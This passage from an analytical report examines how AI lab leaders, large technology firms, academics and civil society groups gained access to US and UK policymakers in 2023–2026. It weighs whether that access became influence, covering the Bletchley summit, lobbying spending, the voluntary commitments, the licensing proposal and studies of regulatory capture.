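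Perrigo (2023) reported in *U.K.'s AI Safety Summit Ends With Limited, but Meaningful, Progress* that Michelle Donelan, then the science and technology secretary, addressed technology executives at a reception at Google DeepMind's headquarters the night before the summit. She told them that the biggest risk was missing out on AI's opportunities.

Academics and civil society figures had a prominent role on the first day. The UK government's *AI Safety Summit 2023* (2023) summaries show that they chaired four of that day's eight roundtables, with Yi Zeng of the Chinese Academy of Sciences and Marietje Schaake of Stanford among the chairs. Government representatives chaired the other four, and no company representative chaired any. Even so, Vidushi Marda of the non-profit REAL ML told Perrigo that most consequential decisions were "pretty opaque to us, even though we are in the room".

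### The second day

The second day was more selective. Before the event, Byline Times (2023) had criticised the plan to restrict the summit to "a small group of governments, companies and experts". The National's *Rishi Sunak to lead talks at first AI Safety Summit* (2023) described two sessions that Sunak would host, one for governments and international bodies and another that also included leading AI companies, academics and civil society. Donelan chaired a parallel meeting for ministers from all the countries at the summit, including China.

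Matt Clifford, a technology investor and Sunak's representative for the summit, explained the company guest list to MPs a week later, in the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee's *Oral evidence* (2023). He said day two had "a separate invite list" with nine developers. Seven were the companies that had made the voluntary commitments at the White House in July. The organisers added Mistral, a new French company that released its models openly, and Musk's company xAI.

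IBM, Nvidia and Palantir were on the summit's attendee list and had signed the White House commitments in September, but they were not among the nine companies in this session. Mistral, a young start-up, got a seat and IBM did not, which is strong evidence that a company's models mattered more than its size at this meeting. The topic partly explains the choice, because the session dealt with government testing of the companies' next models and the organisers needed the firms building them. The four labs shared the room with Amazon, Meta, Inflection, Mistral and xAI, so they were not the only companies with this access.

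Developing AI models did not guarantee a company a place in the session on safety testing. The Chinese developers Alibaba and Tencent were on the summit's attendee list, but Clifford said the organisers had always intended this session for "like-minded" countries. He pointed out that Chinese AI companies did not serve customers outside China, and said it would not have been appropriate to discuss such intrusive testing with China. The UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023) statement lists the participants as ten governments, the European Union and the nine companies.

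Musk is harder to classify because his fame and older companies may have mattered more to his access than his new AI firm. eNCA reported that he attended both days and was due to hold a public question-and-answer session with Sunak afterwards. The record of his meeting with Sunak that day lists Tesla, SpaceX and X, but not xAI.

The guest list for academics and civil society is much less clear. The UK government's *Chair's Summary of the AI Safety Summit 2023, Bletchley Park* (2023) mentions civil society representatives at the meeting of leaders and developers, but does not name them. One was Amba Kak, the executive director of the AI Now Institute. In her speech, which the institute published as *Remarks from AI Now ED Amba Kak on Day 2* (Kak, 2023), she told the leaders and executives that she was "one of woefully few civil society voices in the room". She warned that a handful of companies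 controlled the chips, cloud services and data that AI depends on. She therefore reached the same leaders as the companies' executives on the same day, but she was heavily outnumbered.

No published government account names an academic in that session. Yoshua Bengio is an obvious candidate, because Sunak announced that day that he would lead an international scientific report on AI. The UK government's *World leaders, top AI companies set out plan for safety testing* (2023) quotes Bengio alongside Hassabis and Amodei, but does not say that he attended the session. Bengio also sat on the advisory board of the government's AI taskforce with the head of GCHQ, the signals intelligence agency, as Emran Mian, the senior DSIT official responsible for digital technologies, told MPs. For an individual academic, that route into government may have been more useful than a seat at one summit session.

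### The open letter and the government's answer

Two days before the summit, more than 100 organisations, experts and campaigners published an open letter to Sunak. Cantwell-Corn (2023) reported in *AI Summit is dominated by Big Tech and a “missed opportunity”* that the campaign group Connected by Data, the Trades Union Congress (TUC) and the Open Rights Group had organised the letter. They called the summit a "closed door event" that had marginalised the workers and communities most affected by AI, while the companies building frontier systems sought to shape the rules. They also objected that its focus on remote existential risks left out harms people already faced, such as dismissal by algorithm and discredited predictive policing.

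None of the three organisers was on the attendee list, and neither were Amnesty International, Liberty or Privacy International, which also signed. Two other signatories, the AI Now Institute and Mozilla, did have places at the summit. Computer Weekly's *UK government AI Summit already branded ‘missed opportunity’* also lists among the signatories Tabitha Goldstaub, who had chaired the government's AI Council, and the Cambridge professor Neil Lawrence, who had been interim chair of another official advisory board.

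Some attendees made a similar complaint. In a joint statement, the Ada Lovelace Institute, AI Now, the Algorithmic Justice League and others objected to treating a narrow part of the industry as the main experts on AI.

The government published its fullest public defence of its consultation the day after the letter, but did not mention the letter. Its *AI Safety Summit* (2023) summary of pre-summit engagement acknowledged that attendance was limited and described 24 wider events, most of them with ministers present. It named six partners, none of them a union or a human rights group: the Royal Society, the British Academy, the Alan Turing Institute, the British Standards Institution, techUK and the Founders Forum. The events gave academics and charities a real chance to speak to ministers, but attending one was not equivalent to meeting Sunak.

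When the Labour MP Dawn Butler told Mian that some organisations had felt left out, he replied that the reporting was "probably slightly overdone". He said the split between civil society groups worried about present harms and companies worried about existential risks was "massively oversold", and pointed to the range of groups on the published list. Clifford added that the government had opened one roundtable with a demonstration of bias, in which a model gave less ambitious advice to users who seemed working class.

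Their answers are fairly convincing on the agenda and the first day's guest list, but weaker on access, because the list does not show which few attendees also joined Sunak on the second day. Mian's reply to Butler also did not mention trade unions, whose exclusion was one of the letter's main complaints.

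## What explains the access, and whether it became influence

### Lobbying budgets and frontier models

If lab leaders owed their access to corporate size, the companies with the biggest lobbying budgets should have had the most access. US law requires companies to disclose their federal lobbying spending. Most of the figures below come from Axios' *2024 tech lobbying in review* (2025). Anthropic's 2023 figure comes from the Washington Examiner's *AI giant’s lobbyist spending exploded as it clashed with Trump administration*, and its 2024 figure is the sum of four quarterly filings in Legilist, a lobbying database.

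| Company | 2023 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Meta | $19.3 million | $24.2 million |
| Amazon | $17.8 million | $17.6 million |
| Google | $12.0 million | $12.1 million |
| Apple | $9.6 million | $7.7 million |
| Microsoft | $9.0 million | $9.5 million |
| OpenAI | $260,000 | $1.7 million |
| Anthropic | $210,000 | $720,000 |

In 2023, Meta spent about 40 times as much on lobbying as OpenAI and Anthropic combined. Yet by the Daily Caller News Foundation's count, Altman and Amodei each visited the White House six times, and Zuckerberg never did. The timing is also evidence against spending as the explanation for this access. OpenAI did no lobbying before 2023, but by mid-May that year Altman had met the vice president and testified to the Senate.

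ChatGPT's fame alone might explain Altman's access. Anthropic was neither famous nor large at that point, so Amodei's place at the May meeting is better evidence that having advanced models helped lab leaders get access, although Google's backing may also have helped him.

Spending is only a rough guide to access. The totals cover every subject a company lobbied on, including privacy and child safety, and the share spent on AI is unknown (Henshall, 2024, *Who is spending the most lobbying on AI policy?*). A company whose chief executive can easily get a meeting may need fewer lobbyists. Big budgets also pay for staff-level contact that visitor logs mostly miss. Public Citizen's *Corporate Lobbyists From Every Industry Swarm Washington to Influence AI Regulations* counted 323 people lobbying the White House on AI in the first quarter of 2023 and 921 in the fourth. Corporations and allied trade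 groups hired 85 per cent of the year's AI lobbyists.

OpenAI's and Anthropic's AI models therefore explain their chief executives' access better than company size does. Size is still the more likely explanation for Brad Smith's 30 visits and for much of Google's contact with British ministers.

A later episode also suggests that a lab's models can help its leaders get access to policymakers. In autumn 2025, David Sacks, the Trump administration's adviser on AI, accused Anthropic of "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". The White House nonetheless met Amodei on 17 April 2026 and called the meeting "productive and constructive". The administration was seeking wider access to Mythos, the company's new model, according to Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic, Trump Officials Meet to Discuss Mythos Access* (2026). Officials had little political reason to favour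 Anthropic, so their interest in the model is the most plausible explanation for the meeting. However, Anthropic had grown enormously since 2023, which may also have helped. It spent more than twice as much on lobbying in the first quarter of 2026 as in the whole of 2024.

The access did not protect Anthropic for long. Nolan (2026), in *The week that changed AI*, reported that a phone call from Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, set off a government crackdown on Anthropic in June. The access also did not win Amodei's argument for safeguards on the industry, which Trump had rejected, according to CBS News' *Trump had private dinner with Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei*.

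### Two tests of influence

One way to look for influence is to check whether a policy matches what a company asked for, but a match can mislead because officials may have already wanted the policy or other groups may have asked for it too. *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues, 2026) cites political scientist Daniel Carpenter's argument that a rule can suit an interest group even if the group has not captured the regulator.

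It is hardest to tell whether lobbying worked when policy doesn't change. According to ABC News' *The AI industry uses a light lobbying touch to educate Congress*, lawmakers and lobbyists judged the industry's campaign a success because no bill to regulate AI had moved. But most bills fail, so Congress might well have done nothing anyway. Lobbying may also have worked even when a company didn't get the policy it wanted, since the policy might otherwise have been stricter. It is also hard to know what companies want, because many firms that support regulation in public are much less supportive in private, as Wei, Ezell and colleagues note in *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?* (2024).

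The other test is to trace the company's part in the drafting. This gives better evidence, but governments rarely publish drafts, and a documented contribution may have changed nothing. Tran and colleagues describe a study by Love of 854 federal rules from 2017 to 2023. In about two-thirds of the cases where agencies cited a public comment, they made no change to the binding text. Love argues that agencies acknowledge comments partly to make their rules easier to defend in court. Tracing can also miss earlier influence on which problems officials chose to work on.

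### The voluntary commitments and the executive order

The seven companies certainly influenced the commitments of July 2023, because a voluntary pledge contains only what its signatories accept. They could have refused to sign, so they didn't need good access to have that influence. The match test helps little here, since some of the pledges described what labs already did. OpenAI, for example, had spent six months testing GPT-4 before releasing it, partly with outside contractors, as Matt Clifford told the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee. The drafting test doesn't help either, because so little about the negotiations is public.

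The commitments gained some legal force when Biden issued an executive order on AI on 30 October 2023. The companies had promised to test their models and share information about risks, and the order required developers of the largest new models to report their training plans and safety test results to the government. It also directed the Commerce Department to produce guidance on labelling AI-generated content, which the July pledges had also covered. A think tank executive told Wei and colleagues that company announcements like these in effect set the agenda for regulation.

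That reasonably describes how the pledges fed into the order, but it doesn't show that the labs got what they wanted. The order required something they had offered to do voluntarily. It also covered civil rights and workers, concerns that unions and civil rights leaders had raised with the White House that summer. President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, so the reporting duty lasted less than 15 months.

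The clearest evidence of outside influence on the order concerns RAND, a think tank that does much of its research for the US government. Politico reported in December 2023 that RAND had helped to draft the order and had pushed for the reporting duty. On this evidence, RAND has a better claim than any lab to have shaped that duty, the part of the order that most affected the labs. But RAND's chief executive, Jason Matheny, was then also a trustee of the body that elects some of Anthropic's directors. He had worked in Biden's White House until 2022, which may explain RAND's role better than anything to do with money or AI models.

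RAND had received more than $15 million that year from Open Philanthropy, a grant-maker funded mainly by Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook and an early investor in Anthropic. Open Philanthropy also financed the Horizon Institute for Public Service, which placed fellows working on AI in congressional offices and federal agencies. Unlike the chief executives, those fellows worked inside the offices that wrote policy. Companies can also pay for government posts, and an academic told Wei and colleagues that some roles could not be filled without outside money. A former congressional staffer thought that more technical expertise in an office sometimes made extreme regulation less likely. If so, these posts may matter more than some of the meetings that drew press attention, but their effect on any particular bill is very hard to establish.

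### Altman's licensing proposal

At the Senate hearing in May 2023, Altman proposed a new agency that would license the development of AI models above a certain level of capability and could withdraw a licence if a company broke safety rules. Few other requests from lab leaders in 2023–2024 were as specific or as public.

Blumenthal and Hawley's framework, published that September, called for licensing by an independent body. This matched what Altman wanted but may not reflect his influence, because Gary Marcus, the academic at the same hearing, had also called for a new agency. IBM's witness, Christina Montgomery, wanted rules for particular uses of AI instead. The framework never became law, and by spring 2024 opinion in the House was moving toward IBM's position. Representative Jay Obernolte, the Republican chair of the House AI Task Force, called licensing frontier AI "the wrong path"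 after months of conversations with IBM and its allies, according to the Politico article *In DC, a new wave of AI lobbyists gains the upper hand*. His Democratic co-chair, Ted Lieu, said that before legislating he "would need to know what is the threat or the harm".

IBM was therefore on the winning side of the argument despite having no frontier model and fewer recorded meetings with senior officials. Its conversations with Obernolte are partial evidence of how it made its case, but they do not prove influence, because a Republican sceptical of regulation might have opposed licensing anyway.

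Some critics saw the proposal as an attempt to keep competitors out, in which case its failure was a defeat for OpenAI. Two of the experts Wei and colleagues interviewed gave reasons to doubt this. One said that regulatory barriers to entry hardly matter "when we're talking about billion-dollar training runs". OpenAI may also never have expected Congress to act, and the proposal may have served mainly to make the company look responsible. Either way, Altman's contact with at least 100 members of Congress did not produce the law he publicly asked for.

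### The Senate roadmap

After its nine AI Insight Forums, Schumer's working group published a roadmap in May 2024 that left legislation to Senate committees. Its largest recommendation was that the government spend at least $32 billion a year on non-defence AI research and development. By the end of 2024, Congress had not provided the money.

*US Senate AI Report Meets Mostly Disappointment, Condemnation* (Miller and Hendrix, 2024) collected reactions to the roadmap. IBM's Arvind Krishna commended it, but responses from civil society were almost uniformly negative. Amba Kak and Sarah Myers West of the AI Now Institute called the forums "a stalling tactic" and warned that the money could further strengthen the companies that own AI infrastructure. Spencer Overton, a law professor, found the word "bias" only three times in the document, two of them in the appendix. Suresh Venkatasubramanian,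 a computer scientist who had advised the Biden White House, complained that the roadmap favoured narrow technical research although participants had repeatedly stressed the need for broader work on AI's social effects. Maya Wiley was milder, calling it "a first small step", though she too thought its focus on innovation overshadowed real harms.

These complaints are good evidence that civil society groups had access without much influence. Cody Venzke of the American Civil Liberties Union said that many organisations had given the senators "mountains of evidence" about discrimination, and that the roadmap only acknowledged that some people had concerns.

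The forums are weaker evidence that the labs had influence. The roadmap took the $32 billion figure from the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, an official body that reported in March 2021, 20 months before ChatGPT. Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, chaired it, and its members included executives from Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle. If industry influenced the figure, that influence came from large technology companies and predated the forums. The roadmap also did not propose the licensing agency that Altman had asked for. It proposed little regulation, which suited most technology companies, including those that had no part in the forums, and was also what a bipartisan group of four senators was likely to agree on.

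### The promise of access to models

The British government wanted early access to the labs' models, which neither a university nor IBM could have provided. Sunak announced in June 2023 that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic had promised "early or priority access" to their models for safety research, as DailyAI's *UK Secures Access to Models from OpenAI, DeepMind, and Anthropic* (2023) reported. He had met their chief executives less than three weeks earlier.

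The two sides then had to agree on what access meant. Information Age's *UK government calls for AI infrastructure access ahead of global summit* reports that they discussed sharing model weights. Anthropic said sharing them would have "significant security implications" and preferred to let officials query its models through an interface rather than give them a copy. In November, Clifford told MPs that the government was not asking for full weights "at this stage".

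This is one of the closest matches between a lab's stated position and a government's decision in either country, and press reports show that the subject came up in negotiations. But Clifford gave an independent reason for the choice. He said the government needed to test models in the form the public would use, which did not require the weights. The government did obtain a promise that the companies would not log its tests or use them in future models.

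The agreement that Sunak announced at Bletchley extended testing to nine companies, but Clifford described it as non-binding and said that in theory they could "renege and walk away from it tomorrow". The following spring, the newsletter of the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit, cited Politico's reporting that only Google DeepMind had given the UK's AI Safety Institute access to a model before release, and that OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had not. The published terms were so vague that it is hard to say whether any company broke its word. Access improved later that year, when the British and American institutes tested an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 before release. *AI giants are shying from safety pledges and pushing voluntary model testing* (Hersey, 2025) noted that sharing models was still voluntary in September 2025.

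The labs thus kept control over what they shared and when. This gave them bargaining power that came from owning the models rather than from meeting the prime minister.

Yoshua Bengio's influence on the British agenda is easier to trace than any lab leader's. As chair of the international scientific report on AI safety, he set its agenda and led its expert panel. Clifford told MPs that the 28 participating countries would nominate experts, largely academics, and that the government had asked those countries to avoid people with big commercial interests. No lab executive had a comparable official role. But the report's remit was to summarise the science without recommending policy, so Bengio's role did not give him control over what governments did next.

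### Research on regulatory capture

In February 2024, the House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee warned that the British government risked "inadvertent regulatory capture" if officials relied on a narrow pool of private-sector expertise. It recommended more technical training for officials and more outside criticism of draft policies. The committee did not conclude that companies had already captured British policy.

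Experts on American policy took a similar view. Wei and colleagues held 17 interviews in January and February 2024, mostly with academics, researchers and people at think tanks and advocacy groups. Most interviewees did not think US policy on general-purpose AI was captured, though many worried about how much influence companies had. Wei and colleagues define capture as a policy outcome against the public interest that results from industry influence, so lobbying alone does not count.

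The researchers showed interviewees a list of ways to influence policy and asked which mattered most. Agenda-setting came up in 15 interviews, advocacy (including private meetings and dinners) in 13, industry's influence on academic research in ten, and its control of information in nine. Seven interviewees mentioned status, and one European researcher described politicians who want to be close to "the cool tech CEO". That remark helps explain why lab leaders got so many meetings. The counts show what a small group of informed outsiders believed, not how often these methods worked. The researchers did not approach anyone who worked for a company developing general-purpose models.

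Scholars also disagree about what capture would look like. Most of the interviewees feared weak rules or none at all, and only three discussed companies using regulation against competitors. By contrast, Dickinson (2026) argues in *Law Proofing the Future* that large technology companies will shape any new AI rules to entrench themselves, and that courts should rely on existing general law instead. By that reasoning, he would see the failure of the licensing proposal as avoiding capture, whereas someone worried about weak rules could see it as a victory for industry.

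Written comments to regulators are evidence that is easier to measure. Tran and colleagues collected 2,664 substantial comments on 40 federal proposals and requests for information about AI. Among comments of equal length, those from universities and civil society groups had more than twice as many citations as those from businesses. University comments cited research articles at about eight times the business rate. If companies were overwhelming regulators with technical material, business comments should have contained more of it than the others did. The researchers conclude that there is little support for the idea that companies capture regulators through public comments alone.

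The study covers businesses in general, not just frontier labs, and does not measure whether regulators acted on what they read. It also concerns comments, the least exclusive form of access, since anyone can submit one. Companies that can talk to officials directly may have little reason to put their best evidence in writing. ABC News reported that academics thought members of Congress listened more readily to well-known technology companies than to impartial experts. Max Tegmark, an AI researcher at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, compared countering the industry's lobbying to explaining something to a person "in the front row of a heavy metal concert".
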